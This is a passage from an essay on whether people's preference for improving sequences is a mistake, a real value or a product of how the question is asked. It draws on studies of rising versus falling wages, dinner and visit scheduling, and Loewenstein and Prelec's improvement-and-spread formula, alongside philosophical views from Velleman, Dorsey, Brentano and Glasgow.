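Whether the preference is a mistake depends largely on whether people's feelings respond to changes in their pay or to its level, and on whether they predict those feelings correctly. If people feel each year's pay only as a change from the year before, the rising salary brings four pleasant changes and the falling one four unpleasant ones, so the rising salary is better even under the additive theory. But if their feelings depend on the level of their pay, the order makes no difference to the total, and someone who gives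 up money to avoid the downward steps gets nothing in return.

Kahneman and colleagues think people often judge a long-lasting state by the moment of entering it. Most people are surprised to learn that paraplegics are not always miserable and that lottery winners are not especially happy, perhaps because they picture the accident or the win and not the years afterward. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) attribute such errors to people underestimating how far they will adapt and exaggerating the importance of whatever they are paying attention to (the focusing illusion). Someone comparing two pay schedules is probably paying attention to whether pay rises or falls. If they would get used to each cut within weeks, four cuts over five years would cause little distress in total.

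But loss aversion cannot fully explain how people order events. In Loewenstein's calendar experiment, many students moved the French dinner from the second weekend to the first once there was a lobster dinner on the third. This left an evening at home between the two dinners, a drop that the other order avoided. As Loewenstein and Prelec note, people who disliked drops should have become keener on the second weekend. A five-weekend version added ordinary evenings at home between the original three dates, which should have weakened any contrast. The result was much the same, with 89% choosing the later date for the French dinner when there was no lobster dinner and 51% when there was one.

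### Contrasts that people expect but do not feel

People may also put the best event last because they expect it to seem better after something worse. The clearest evidence that they can be wrong about this is Novemsky and Ratner's *The Time Course and Impact of Consumers' Erroneous Beliefs about Hedonic Contrast* (2003). Across four experiments, people expected to enjoy an experience more if it followed a worse one, even in cases where the worse one did not increase their enjoyment.

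In one of the experiments, people ate a jellybean after a better or worse flavor, and the earlier flavor made no difference to how much they enjoyed it. They remembered this correctly a short time later. But they still expected their enjoyment of ice cream and songs to depend on what came before. After a long delay, people falsely remembered feeling a contrast, unless they had concentrated on their enjoyment during the experience.

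These results are better evidence that people are mistaken than the choices themselves are, because they compare how people expected to feel with how they felt. They also suggest why people don't learn from experience. Someone who eats the Greek dinner first may enjoy the French one no more than if they had eaten it first, but later remember the order as having helped.

But jellybeans are a small pleasure, and contrast is sometimes real. Zellner, Strickhouser and Tornow report in *Disconfirmed hedonic expectations produce perceptual contrast, not assimilation* that it is the usual result when people rate something after sampling other things. Novemsky and Ratner therefore show that people expect contrast too readily, but a better dinner may still sometimes be more enjoyable after a worse one.

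People are also poor at forecasting other changes in their enjoyment. In two experiments, Kahneman and Jackie Snell found that people poorly predicted how their taste for ice cream, low-fat yogurt or music would change if they had it repeatedly for a week. But these errors have no fixed direction, so they don't by themselves explain why most people prefer improvement.

### The view from the end

People may also err by choosing as if they were looking back on the whole series. The last outcome is usually the easiest to recall, so it gets too much weight. Loewenstein and Prelec describe a study by William Ross and Itamar Simonson in which people compared winning $85 and then losing $15 with losing $15 and then winning $85. Both orders leave a person $70 richer, but people overwhelmingly preferred to end with the win.

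Kahneman and colleagues argue that memory makes such errors hard to avoid. People can learn from experience only what they remember of it, and in experiments with cold water and colonoscopies, their memories reflected the worst and last moments of pain much more than how long the pain lasted. A person who chooses by such memories will favor good endings even when that means more pain overall.

However, a good ending can have lasting benefits. Frederick and Loewenstein give the example of a baseball fan with tickets for two games in one day. If he expects to remember mainly the second game, he may hope that the star pitcher plays in that one. The pleasure of remembering it is real, and the additive theory includes it in the total. The fan is mistaken only if he gives the ending more weight than the experience and the memories together justify.

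People tend to accept that ignoring the length of an experience is a mistake. When Kahneman and colleagues drew people's attention to length, they agreed that it matters. When people saw a short painful episode and a longer one side by side on paper, they almost always chose the short one. This is good evidence of error, because people are correcting themselves by their own standards. It doesn't show whether they would also give up a preference for improvement.

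### Rising pay and falling pay

Wages are a good test because people can save them, unlike a French dinner. Someone who wants their standard of living to rise can take falling pay and save part of the early income. Any pleasure they get from spending more each year is available under either pay schedule, so a preference for rising pay needs some other justification.

In *Do Workers Prefer Increasing Wage Profiles?*, Loewenstein and Sicherman (1991) asked museum visitors about jobs that were identical except in how the pay changed over time. Of these visitors, 83% preferred a salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over five years to one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000. Economists had generally assumed that workers would prefer falling pay if the total was the same, because they would get more of the money sooner.

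Suppose each year's pay arrives at the start of the year and savings earn 5% interest. The table shows what a person on the falling salary could do.

| Year | Rising salary | Falling salary | Spending on the falling salary | Left in savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $23,000 | $27,000 | $23,194 | $3,806 |
| 2 | $24,000 | $26,000 | $24,194 | $5,802 |
| 3 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,194 | $5,898 |
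| 4 | $26,000 | $24,000 | $26,194 | $3,999 |
| 5 | $27,000 | $23,000 | $27,194 | $5 |

In the first year the person spends $23,194 and saves $3,806, which grows with interest to $3,996 by the second year. They keep saving until the third year and then draw on the money. Every year they spend $194 more than the rising salary would have paid them, and their standard of living rises just as fast. The extra money would be about $79 a year at 2% interest and about $380 at 10%.

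Loewenstein and Sicherman explained to respondents that if they took falling pay and saved suitably, they could spend more in every year. They wanted to know whether people who chose rising pay were irrational and would change their answer once they understood the reasoning. The explanation had little effect, and respondents still preferred rising pay.

Frederick and colleagues see reason to doubt that the preference for improving sequences is a mistake, because people who break the rules of the discounted utility model usually see nothing to correct. For example, people discount large sums less than small ones, and the difference gets larger when they judge both in quick succession. Frederick and colleagues contrast this with the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge that a woman called Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. Many people see on reflection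 that this is impossible.

Standing by a choice is only weak evidence that it is right. Some of the museum visitors may not have followed or believed the argument about saving. It matters more whether they had a reason that the table leaves out.

### Reasons to prefer rising pay

One such reason is self-control. The table assumes that the person sets aside $3,806 in the first year and has almost $5,900 in savings by the third, without spending any of it on anything else. Someone who spends whatever they earn would see their standard of living fall every year. Rising pay prevents this, because in effect the employer does the saving. For people who know they are bad at saving, $194 a year, less than 1% of the average salary, is a low price for that. Frederick and colleagues suggest that either a worry about self-control or a general wariness of falling pay could justify the choice.

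If people choose a rising salary because they expect to mismanage the money, the choice is sensible, but it isn't evidence that they like improvement or that a rising order feels best. Loewenstein and Prelec quote Adam Smith's description of a man who lives within his income and is content because his situation gets a little better every day. Smith's man improves his situation by saving, which a disciplined person on a falling salary could do too.

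People may also expect the pattern to continue. Frederick and Loewenstein suggest that people read a series like 4, 3, 2 as the start of 4, 3, 2, 1, even when the experimenter tells them not to. If the pattern continued for a sixth year, the job with rising pay would pay $28,000 and the other $22,000. That $6,000 gap is more than five times the saver's gain, which is about $1,077 by the start of the fifth year. People who think this way have misread the survey question, but the same habit could help them choose a real job.

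A raise can also be a source of pride, and a pay cut can look like a demotion. Economists often treat pay as a sign of productivity, and workers may do the same. A person on falling pay cannot get the feeling of a raise by saving money. The additive theory counts any enjoyment of that feeling, which need only be worth more than $194 a year to make rising pay the better choice.

Loewenstein and Sicherman found that people preferred rising payments more strongly when the money was a wage than when it came from another source. This supports the explanation based on pride and standing. Poor self-control would be as much of a problem with any other regular income, so it cannot easily explain the difference.

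### Raising the price of the preference

In *Violations of Present-Value Maximization in Income Choice*, Gigliotti and Sopher (1997) tested whether people prefer rising pay only because they give up little money by choosing it. The present value of a series of payments is its worth today at a given interest rate, and someone who can save and borrow freely at that rate should always choose the series with the highest present value. About two-thirds of the subjects chose otherwise. When Gigliotti and Sopher increased the amount of money lost by such choices, the share fell substantially, but a sizable group kept making them. Gigliotti and Sopher concluded that these people could not, or would not, separate the timing of their income from the timing of their spending.

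This is stronger evidence of a mistake than the museum survey, since many people gave up the preference once it became expensive. But it doesn't show why the rest kept it. Gigliotti and Sopher mention limited reasoning, self-management and a liking for certain sequences as possible explanations. Other evidence suggests that people can ignore large differences in total pay. Frederick and colleagues report a study by Christopher Hsee, Robert Abelson and Peter Salovey in which people rated a rising salary as highly as a falling one that paid much more in total.

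In *Preference for increasing wages*, Duffy and Smith (2013) examined whether the size of the payments matters. In each of four studies, people considered a constant series of payments and several increasing ones. The larger the payments, the more people preferred the increasing series. This is hard to explain as carelessness about small sums, because people should think harder when more money is involved. It may fit the self-control explanation better, since a larger early payment gives people more to waste.

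Duffy and Smith also found no sign that the effect of payment size was related to their measure of diminishing marginal utility, which means that each extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has more. They found no link between preferring increasing payments and preferring improving sequences of other things. If a single habit of judging by slope caused both preferences, people with one would tend to have the other. Saving the French dinner for last may therefore be reasonable even if turning down the falling salary is a mistake.

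## The case that the order of events matters in itself

Two people can agree about how every moment of a life felt and still disagree about how good the life was. The philosopher Larry Temkin thinks a life's total well-being leaves out its direction. Dorsey (2015) quotes his example in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*. One person's well-being over five twenty-year stretches is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and another person has the same levels in reverse order. Each life adds up to 250, so the additive theory ranks them equally. If the falling life ended at 12 instead of 10, the theory would rank it higher than the rising one.

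Philosophers who agree with Temkin disagree about why direction matters. Some think that improvement is good in itself. Others, following David Velleman, think that later events change the meaning of earlier ones, and that lives that improve usually go better for that reason. Only the first view gives much support to saving the best dinner until last, because a French dinner can be an improvement on a Greek one but can hardly change what the Greek dinner meant.

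### Improvement as a good

Franz Brentano, a German philosopher who died in 1917, held that a change from worse to better is preferable to the reverse, even if both contain the same amount of good. Philosophers call this principle *bonum progressionis*, the good of progress. His argument for such claims rests on a test of value, which *Brentano's Case for Optimism* (Dewalque, 2019) explains. On this test, something is good if it is correct to love it, and people can sometimes experience an attitude as the only fitting one, much as they experience a simple truth as evident. The same goes for preferences. This argument gives someone who feels no preference for progress little reason to acquire one.

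Brentano also believed that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. This seems compatible with his principle of progress only if progress is itself a further good to be added to the others. In the 1930s his follower Georg Katkov restricted the principle of progress to individual lives, because he denied that one being's happiness can make up for another's misery. On his view, if some people suffer early in a century and different people flourish later, the upward trend adds no value.

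Joshua Glasgow, a more recent defender, begins his argument with loss. If Dora loses someone she loves, she is sad for a long time afterward. Glasgow thinks the drop in her well-being is bad for her in addition to the sad moments that follow it. In his words, "It is bad to be worse off than you used to be."

In the early 1980s Michael Slote argued that goods count for more when they come late in life. He described two politicians. One spends years out of power, wins office late, and dies at an old age while still in office. The other wins the same office young, does as much good with it, and then loses it permanently. Slote expected most people to think the first man was more fortunate.

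Slote holds that a success counts for more because of when it happens, whereas Glasgow holds that the rise or fall itself matters. Slote's example of a politician is a problem for the additive theory only if equal amounts of well-being contribute differently to a life with early success and a life with late success. If late success only makes the politician happier at the time than early success would, the theory can count that happiness like any other.

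### How later events change earlier ones

Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, interprets Slote in this stronger way and offers a similar pair of lives. One rises from a deprived childhood, a troubled youth and early setbacks to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other falls from a blissful childhood and early triumphs to disasters in midlife and a miserable old age. Each moment in one life has a counterpart of equal well-being in the other. Velleman thinks most people would still judge the rising life better. He doesn't need everyone to agree, because the additive theory implies that order can never make a difference. If the judgment is even reasonable to consider, a theory shouldn't rule it out in advance.

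Velleman accepts Slote's verdict about the politicians but not his explanation of it. He suspects that a politician who knew nothing about his own life would not care whether ten successful years came in his thirties or his fifties. The politician would start to care if he learned that the later success would complete a slow ascent and the earlier one would come just before a collapse.

Velleman argues that a benefit's contribution to a life depends partly on how it relates to what came before, not just on whether the life improves. Suppose a politician's years of struggle end either when he wins an election or when he wins the lottery and retires, and that his well-being rises by the same amount in both cases. The election makes his struggle worthwhile, but the lottery win makes it pointless.

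The view that the order of events matters in itself would explain why people think it important to learn from misfortune. If only total well-being mattered, someone invited to learn from a personal tragedy could reasonably reply that they would rather read a book, since an equally valuable lesson from the book would add just as much. Velleman thinks that learning from the tragedy does more, because the suffering is then "not just offset but redeemed". Similarly, ten bad years of marriage may end in divorce and a happy second marriage, or they may lead to happiness in the first. Even if the daily feelings are the same, a person may regard the ten years as wasted if the marriage ended, but as the foundation of their happiness if it lasted.

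Velleman also objects that, on the additive theory, an unhappy childhood permanently lowers the best total a person can hope for. Readers of a biography, he says, do not finish the early chapters thinking that the subject is already fifteen years "in the hole". This objection is weaker than the marriage example, because someone can admire how a life turned out and still think that fifteen miserable years were a loss that no later success could fully make up.

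If Velleman is right, order matters mostly where people have projects, relationships and hardships to redeem. Wages fit this description better than restaurant dinners do, because a raise can show that earlier work was worthwhile. This may partly explain why people prefer rising payments more strongly when the payments are wages. Anyone citing Velleman to defend eating Greek food before French food would have to explain how the second meal changes the significance of the first.

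### Hidden differences in happiness

Defenders of the additive theory suspect that people who prefer the rising life have failed to hold the moments equal. Such people may assume, for instance, that adults feel successes and disasters more intensely than children do. A late success would then bring more happiness than an early one, and a late disaster more misery.

Velleman doubts this. He says that people asked to explain their preference would say that, other things being equal, a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse, not that the best retirement is better than the best childhood. But people's explanations don't reliably show what they imagined. In the jellybean experiments, people expected contrasts in enjoyment that they did not then feel. Someone who pictures a ruined old man probably pictures him remembering better days, and those regrets are part of how his old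 age feels. To keep the totals equal, his childhood would have to be happier by the same amount, which is easy to forget.

A related reply, which Dorsey finds in Fred Feldman's *Pleasure and the Good Life*, is that a life's improvement or decline matters because of the feelings it causes. People grieve for lost jobs and reputations, and they enjoy having overcome something. As a hedonist, Feldman thinks that pleasure and pain determine how good a life is for the person living it, and he adds them up. He can therefore count this grief and enjoyment without giving order any value of its own.

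Dorsey tests this reply on O. J. Simpson, the football star whose reputation collapsed after his murder trial and who later went to prison. He compares Simpson with an invented person, J. O. Nospmis, who goes to prison for robbery at 25 and then becomes a celebrated basketball coach. Suppose Simpson hates being in jail but does not mind that he used to be better off. Dorsey still thinks Nospmis's life has something good about it that Simpson's lacks, even if neither of them ever wanted a life with a particular shape. The difference therefore can't come from satisfying such a wish.

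This is a good answer for anyone who shares Dorsey's judgment after making both suppositions, but it will not convince someone who suspects that readers are still picturing an unhappy Simpson.

### Which stretch of time has to improve?

If improvement is good in itself, it should be good in a year or a weekend as well as in a whole life. Dorsey compares two weekends with the same highs and lows. In the first, he has a great time watching football on Friday but drinks too much, feels terrible on Saturday and is only slightly better on Sunday. In the second, the hangover comes first, after drinking on Thursday, and the great evening is on Sunday. Glasgow accepts that the second weekend is better, but Dorsey thinks the order makes very little difference.

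To address the possible reply that only the direction of a whole life matters, Dorsey imagines people who exist only from Friday to Sunday. He still sees no advantage in having the hangover first.

He gives other cases in which he thinks direction does not matter:

- Two people spend their lives attached to machines that stimulate pleasure. One machine raises the pleasure in steps twice a year, and the other lowers it by the same steps. The totals are equal.
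- Two people have equally successful lives with no serious low points, and each drinks a glass of red wine every week. One comes to enjoy the wine slightly more over the years and the other slightly less.
- John Riggins, an American football player, reached the high point of his career at 33. Jack McKeon, a baseball manager, won the World Series in his seventies.

Dorsey concludes that an upward slope is only a sign of something valuable, namely a relation between events, such as when a long project succeeds. On this view, which is close to Velleman's, Riggins's early peak is no defect, because football careers peak early. The view also explains why it seems unimportant whether a hangover or bare pleasure intensifies or fades over time.

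However, many people do seem to care about the order of events in short sequences. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 48 visitors to a Chicago museum to schedule one weekend with an irritating aunt who cooks badly and one with former colleagues they liked. When the choice was between this weekend and the next, 90% put the aunt first. When the second weekend was six months away, only 52% did. When both weekends were about six months away and a week apart, 83% did. Loewenstein and Prelec treat the 52% result as a reversal, although a slight majority still put the aunt first.

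They suggest that people judge events as a sequence when the events are close together and similar enough to compare. Dorsey thinks shape matters in a life but not in a weekend, whereas these visitors' preference for improvement was strongest over a single week. The comparison is not quite fair to Dorsey, because ordinary impatience can have more effect over a long gap, and over a short one people may simply want to stop dreading the visit to the aunt.

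In another study, 101 museum visitors decided when to use two coupons for fancy dinners. The median choice for the second dinner was 8 weeks away with no deadline, 12 weeks with a four-month deadline, and 26 weeks with a two-year deadline. A deadline gives people no reason to wait longer. Loewenstein and Prelec's explanation is that people spread treats over whatever period they have in mind, and the deadlines led them to consider a longer one.

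A whole life has a natural beginning and end, but someone who values the order of dinners or weekends in itself has to decide where the sequence starts and stops. These answers suggest that people often use the boundaries given in the question.

### What an additive theory can accept

The dispute is partly about what to count when adding up the well-being in a life. A later book chapter, also titled *Well-Being and Time*, defends a strict version of this sum, in which no period of life inherently counts for less than another and a life's story matters only when it affects experience. On this view, if the couple in Velleman's example never feel differently about their bad years, reconciling adds nothing to those years. Anyone convinced by Velleman will think this leaves out the example's point, that reconciling can make those years count for more even if the couple's feelings about them don't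 change.

Velleman assumes that a person's well-being at a moment depends only on what happens at that moment, and infers that a sum of moments must miss any relation between events. Dorsey replies that the relation could affect how well the person is doing at each moment, so order would matter only by changing the values being added. The ten difficult years would be less bad for someone if they were part of a marriage that succeeded, and the additive theory could count them as less bad.

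A drawback of this view is that how well someone was doing at thirty can depend on what happens at sixty. Velleman rejects this, saying that later events cannot change a former self's daily well-being. Others find it less strange. For example, a review of Samuel Scheffler's *One Life to Lead* in the London Review of Books describes the present as part of an extended history that helps determine the present's significance.

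Dorsey's proposal does not help Kahneman and colleagues, because their theory adds up feelings that people could report at the time, and nobody can report at thirty whether their marriage will recover. The proposal still involves adding, but it gives up the idea that a continuous record of feelings contains everything that should be added.

### A formula for improvement and spread

Psychologists can study people's concern for the order of events without deciding whether it is justified. In Loewenstein and Prelec's model, people care about the total utility of a sequence, how much it improves, and how evenly it spreads the good outcomes.

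The model compares a sequence with an even one that has the same total. Suppose there are n periods with utilities u₁ to uₙ. For each period t:

d_t = (t/n) × (u₁ + … + uₙ) − (u₁ + … + u_t)

The first part is the utility that would have arrived by then if the total had been spread evenly. The second is the utility that has actually arrived. If d_t is positive, the person has used up less than an even share, so the remaining periods are better on average than those already past. If it is negative, leaner times are coming. The value of the sequence is:

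Value = Σ u_t + β × Σ d_t + σ × Σ |d_t|

The second term measures improvement, and a positive β (beta) means that the person likes improvement. The third measures unevenness regardless of sign, so a negative σ (sigma) means that the person likes to spread good things out.

The measures depend on the whole sequence, not on individual steps. The sequence 4, 2, 3, 1, 2, 0 contains two upward steps, but at every point the future is worse on average than the past. Similarly, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 goes up and down more often than 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, but it counts as more even.

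### The lobster dinner again

Loewenstein and Prelec apply the formula to the lobster-dinner study. Most students in that study put a French dinner on the second weekend, but a majority no longer did so when a lobster dinner was planned for the third.

Let an evening at home be worth 0, the French dinner 1 and the lobster dinner 2. With β = 0.1 and σ = −0.2, which are illustrative numbers, the formula gives:

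| Sequence | d₁ | d₂ | Improvement | Unevenness | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, home, home (1, 0, 0) | −0.67 | −0.33 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Home, French, home (0, 1, 0) | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| French, home, lobster (1, 0, 2) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.90 |
| Home, French, lobster (0, 1, 2) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.80 |

The last deviation, d₃, is always zero because the whole total has arrived by then. The later French dinner scores higher without the lobster dinner (0.87 to 0.70), but the earlier one scores higher with it (2.90 to 2.80). The formula therefore reproduces the reversal, which no separable model can do.

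But the model produces the reversal only for someone with unexpected tastes. Neither lobster sequence has a negative deviation, so neither involves a decline in the model's sense. They differ only in d₁, which is 0 in one and 1 in the other, so moving the French dinner to the second weekend changes the value by β + σ. The reversal requires β + σ to be below zero, and here it is −0.1.

In Loewenstein and Prelec's account, people like improving sequences and dislike worsening ones even more, a version of loss aversion for whole sequences. They therefore expect both β + σ, the liking for improvement in their formula, and β − σ, the dislike of decline, to be positive. But then anyone who likes improvement at all should put the French dinner on the second weekend, whether or not the plan includes lobster.

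Changing the value of the lobster dinner doesn't remove the conflict. If the dinner is worth more than 2, the condition stays the same, and if it is worth less, the condition gets stricter. With the same utilities, the five-weekend version of the study also has a stricter condition, that β be less than 0.6 times the size of σ.

### Adding impatience

Loewenstein and Prelec also give a more general version of the model, which discounts later periods. They do not discuss the conflict, but this version can remove it. Suppose that β = 0.3 and σ = −0.2, so that β + σ is positive, as they expect. For three weekends, the improvement term is equivalent to weighting the weekends 0.7, 1 and 1.3. If the lobster dinner is on the third weekend, moving the French dinner from the first to the second adds 0.3 through the higher weight and subtracts 0.2 for unevenness, so the person waits.

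Now suppose that the person also discounts the second weekend by 15%. Its weight falls to 0.85, so the gain from waiting is only 0.15. This is less than the penalty for unevenness, so the person takes the French dinner first. Without the lobster dinner, waiting makes the sequence more even, so they still wait, and the reversal returns.

With these numbers, the discount must be more than 10% for a single week. At a constant rate, that would leave less than 1% of an outcome's value after a year. Loewenstein and Prelec use a discount function that falls steeply at first and then levels off, which allows a large drop between this weekend and the next. But they explain the aunt study by saying that discounting is fairly weak over two weeks. A smaller discount is enough if β is only slightly larger than the size of σ.

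The lobster-dinner study is therefore better evidence that people like to spread treats out than that they like sequences to improve. Even when discounting produces the reversal, the person takes the French dinner early because improvement adds too little to outweigh discounting and the wish to spread treats out.

### How well the formula fits

Loewenstein and Prelec measured the tastes for improvement and spread by having 52 museum visitors rate all 30 possible orders of five weekends, of which one was very enjoyable, two were moderately enjoyable and two were boring. They then estimated β and σ for each person. β was positive for 40 of the 52, meaning they liked improvement, and σ was negative for 35, meaning they liked spread. The expected combination, a negative σ and a β larger than σ's absolute value, fitted 22 people, compared with about 6.5 by chance.

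These counts imply that β + σ was positive for at least 27 people, so at most 25 (48%) could have had the tastes that produce the three-weekend reversal without discounting. Slightly more than half of people chose the early French dinner in the lobster studies, so differences between individuals may explain much of the conflict. The average coefficients, 0.28 for β and −0.13 for σ, do not produce the reversal.

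The new formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.60 with the actual ratings, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The discounted utility model's correlation was 0.38 when it could give later weekends more weight and 0.08 when it could not. The new formula had more adjustable numbers, which makes a closer fit easier. Its correlation fell to 0.52 when the value of a moderately enjoyable weekend was fixed halfway between the other two.

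The formula's largest error was for the steadily rising order 0, 0, 1, 1, 2. It predicted that this order would be rated highest, but people gave it an average of 6.11 out of 10. They gave their highest average rating, 7.32, to 1, 0, 1, 0, 2, which ends well but also starts with something pleasant and never has two boring weekends in a row. The formula's predictions were too high for every order that did have two in a row.

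Loewenstein and Prelec tested separability directly with 57 other visitors. They compared sequences that differed in a single weekend, which was either boring or very enjoyable. If preferences were separable, changing that weekend in the same way in every sequence would not change their ranking. The rankings did change, and in the direction the formula predicted in 29 of 36 comparisons. For example, a very enjoyable fourth weekend lowered the rank of a sequence whose other good weekends were already late.

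All the weekends were imaginary, so people who prefer an improving sequence in a hypothetical choice may still take the best weekend early when the choice is real. None of the weekends was worse than boring, so the results may not apply to pains.

### Order or anticipation?

Even a perfect fit would not show that people value order itself, because the improvement term has a second meaning. Suppose that each outcome gives its utility once in every earlier period, as anticipation, and once in every later period, as memory. For the sequence 0, 1, 2, the French dinner gives one period of anticipation and the lobster dinner gives two, so anticipated utility is 1 + 4, or 5. Recollected utility is 1, since only the French dinner has a period after it. Half the difference is 2, which is exactly the improvement in the table. Loewenstein and Prelec show that this holds for any sequence:

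Σ d_t = (anticipated utility − recollected utility) / 2

The formula subtracts the utility of pleasant memories, but it does not require anyone to dislike them. For a given number of periods and total utility, anticipated and recollected utility always add up to the same amount, because an event that moves one period later gains a period of anticipation and loses a period of memory. A person who adds up all these feelings will therefore choose as if β were positive if a period of anticipation is worth more to them than a period of memory, and as if β were negative if memory is worth more.

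A positive β therefore fits Glasgow's view that improvement is good in itself, but it fits equally well with savoring being stronger than the pleasure of memory. The preference for spread doesn't show that order matters in itself either, because Loewenstein had already explained the lobster-dinner reversal by anticipation with diminishing returns, without giving order any value.

Some students switched their choice when Loewenstein and Prelec merely mentioned dinner at home. Their answers are more helpful to the case that order matters in itself, since expected feelings cannot explain them. But they would be awkward evidence for the views of Brentano, Slote and Glasgow, because the order of events was the same before anyone mentioned the dinner at home.

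## The case that the question asked creates the preference

When Loewenstein and Prelec mentioned dinner at home, some students moved their French dinner to the later date, although this told them nothing new about their evenings. Perhaps they had no settled preference about the order, and worked one out from whatever the question brought to mind. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. Someone might save the best for last when asked one question and put it first when asked another. If preferences about order are mostly of this kind, there is often no settled preference for the other views to justify or correct.

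Frederick and Loewenstein make the fullest case for this view, even though Loewenstein had run several of the studies that established the preference for improvement. They point out that in nearly all of those studies, people chose between or rated ready-made sequences that differed in trend. When one row of numbers goes up and another goes down, the direction is the easiest thing to notice, and going up sounds better than going down.

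### Nine considerations

They list nine reasons why someone might care how a series of events unfolds:

| Reasons to want improvement | Reasons to want decline | Reasons to want an even spread |
|---|---|---|
| Savoring pleasures and dreading pains | Later rewards may never arrive | Each extra treat adds less pleasure |
| Contrast with what came before | Money that comes early can earn interest | Fairness between present and future selves |
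| Expecting the trend to continue | Caring less about what happens later | A rule of thumb to divide things equally |

The middle column gives the usual reasons for impatience. In the last column, fairness between selves means treating oneself at 30 and at 35 like two people who deserve equal shares. The rule of thumb leads to the same equal shares with less thought.

A person can find all nine considerations reasonable, but Frederick and Loewenstein claim that the form of the question affects which ones come to mind. They expect people choosing between trends to notice contrasts and where a trend may lead. They expect people setting a price to think about interest and lost opportunities, and people dividing up a fixed number of events to think about equal shares. They cite a similar finding that people avoid a gamble with unknown odds when it is next to one with known odds, but that this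 aversion shrinks or disappears when they judge each gamble alone.

They accept that people may still have true preferences. In their view, a true preference would reflect how someone ranks these considerations, and the answer to a single question may show only which one came to mind most easily.

A list this long can explain almost any result afterward, because it includes reasons for every possible order and no rule for weighing them. The account is easier to test where it makes predictions, as it did for pricing and allocation.

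### The aunt in six months

Even when people only choose between orders, the one they prefer can depend on the dates. In Loewenstein and Prelec's study of visits to an aunt and to friends, most people put the aunt first when the visits were a week apart, whether the first visit was this weekend or in 26 weeks. Only about half put her first when one visit was this weekend and the other was six months later.

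These answers are hard to get from one set of time weights. Let w₀ be the weight on this weekend, w₁ the weight on the next, and so on. Let F be the utility of seeing the friends and A the utility of seeing the aunt.

- Putting the aunt first this weekend means that w₀A + w₁F is greater than w₀F + w₁A. Since F is greater than A, w₁ must be greater than w₀.
- By the same reasoning, putting her first in 26 weeks means that w₂₇ is greater than w₂₆.
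- Someone who would put her first in any two consecutive weekends must give each weekend more weight than the one before, so w₂₆ is greater than w₀. They should then put her first even when the visits are six months apart. But 23 of the 48 visitors put the friends first, which requires w₀ to be greater than w₂₆.

The argument depends on an assumption about the weekends in between, which the questions did not cover. Weights that rose over the first week, fell later and rose again after week 26 would fit all three answers. The contradiction also applies only to a minority, since most people still put the aunt first when the visits were six months apart. At least 10 of the 48 must have given all three of the answers the argument needs. The dinner study provides a clearer contradiction because its majority answers conflict without any such assumption.

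Savoring and dread explain part of the pattern. With the numbers used earlier to illustrate Loewenstein's model, an event worth 100 today is worth 102.4 in a week and about 18 in 26 weeks. Someone with these values would see the aunt this weekend rather than next, but would prefer to put her off for six months. The event is worth only about 17 in 27 weeks, so the same person should see the friends first when the visits are 26 and 27 weeks away, but 83% of the visitors chose to see the aunt first.

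Loewenstein and Prelec compare the two visits to magnets, which hardly affect each other at a distance but can flip each other when they are close. Ni (2010) developed this idea in *Contrast effects on sequence assessments* and found that people preferred improvement more strongly when the events were closer together or more alike. Ni argues that the gap between two events affects how strongly people contrast them, whereas their distance from the present affects only how much people discount them. This would explain why the preference for seeing the aunt first mostly returned when both visits were far off but only a week apart.

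Frederick and Loewenstein doubt that the study shows anything specific to sequences. The visitors may have wanted to get the visit to the aunt over with, and might have said the same if it had been the only event to schedule.

### Choosing a dinner and paying for it

Frederick and Loewenstein tested whether pricing changes the preferred order by describing two free dinners, a month apart, to 340 students and airline travelers. One dinner was at an expensive French restaurant and the other at a cheaper Greek one. Half of the respondents said which order they preferred, and 51% put the Greek dinner first. The others said which order they would pay more for, and only 37% put the Greek dinner first.

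The difference supports their prediction, but 51% amounts to no preference, so this sample had hardly any preference for improvement that the pricing question could remove.

In a follow-up, 140 Princeton undergraduates answered both questions. Of these, 131 gave the same answer to each, and about two-thirds of the group favored having the French dinner first. Frederick and Loewenstein suggest that the students resolved the conflict by deciding that it is irrational to pay more for a delay. But the order of the questions also mattered, since 76% said they would pay more for French first when the pricing question came first, compared with 56% when it came second. Even with both questions in front of them, students tended to stick with whichever answer they gave first.

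People may also choose against their own predictions. In a study by Christopher Hsee, 68% predicted that four dinners rising in value from $20 to $50 would be a better experience overall than four dinners that fell in value but were worth $10 more in total. Yet 51% chose the falling series, so at least 19% chose the one they expected to enjoy less.

Frederick and Loewenstein described an experiment with unpleasant tasks on three consecutive days: an electric shock followed by a blood sample, 90 seconds with a hand in ice water, and counting the word "the" in some paragraphs. Of 131 students who chose an order, 73% wanted the worst task first. Two other groups each stated the lowest payment they would accept for one of the orders, and the amounts did not differ. In another study, 150 students priced both orders, and 65% asked for the same amount for each.

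These results are compatible with a single, weak preference. People who even slightly prefer one order will show it when they choose, but will set different prices only if they think the difference is worth money. Many people could prefer the shock on Monday without wanting an extra dollar to have it on Wednesday.

Frederick and Loewenstein found that people's preferences about when to eat ketchup reversed when they set a price instead of choosing a date. They asked people waiting for fireworks in Boston to imagine eating three fluid ounces of it for a professor, who would pay them that day regardless of when they ate it. Among those given a choice of dates, 81% preferred to eat it that day rather than the next day or in three months. But only 14% of those who set a price asked for less to eat it that day than on the later dates, and most people whose prices differed asked for more to eat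 it that day. Carelessness does not seem to explain this, because the reversal was just as large among people who did well on a short reasoning test.

However, pricing does not always make people postpone unpleasant things. Loewenstein's students asked for more money to clean hamster cages in a year than in the coming week, and they offered more to avoid a distant shock than an immediate one. Loewenstein and Prelec describe a study in which nonsmokers said how much they would have to be paid immediately to smoke a pack of cigarettes now or in one, five or ten years. They asked for more as the delay grew. The ketchup study also paid people up front and asked them for a price for each date, so the method alone cannot explain why its results were the opposite.

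### Money without a source

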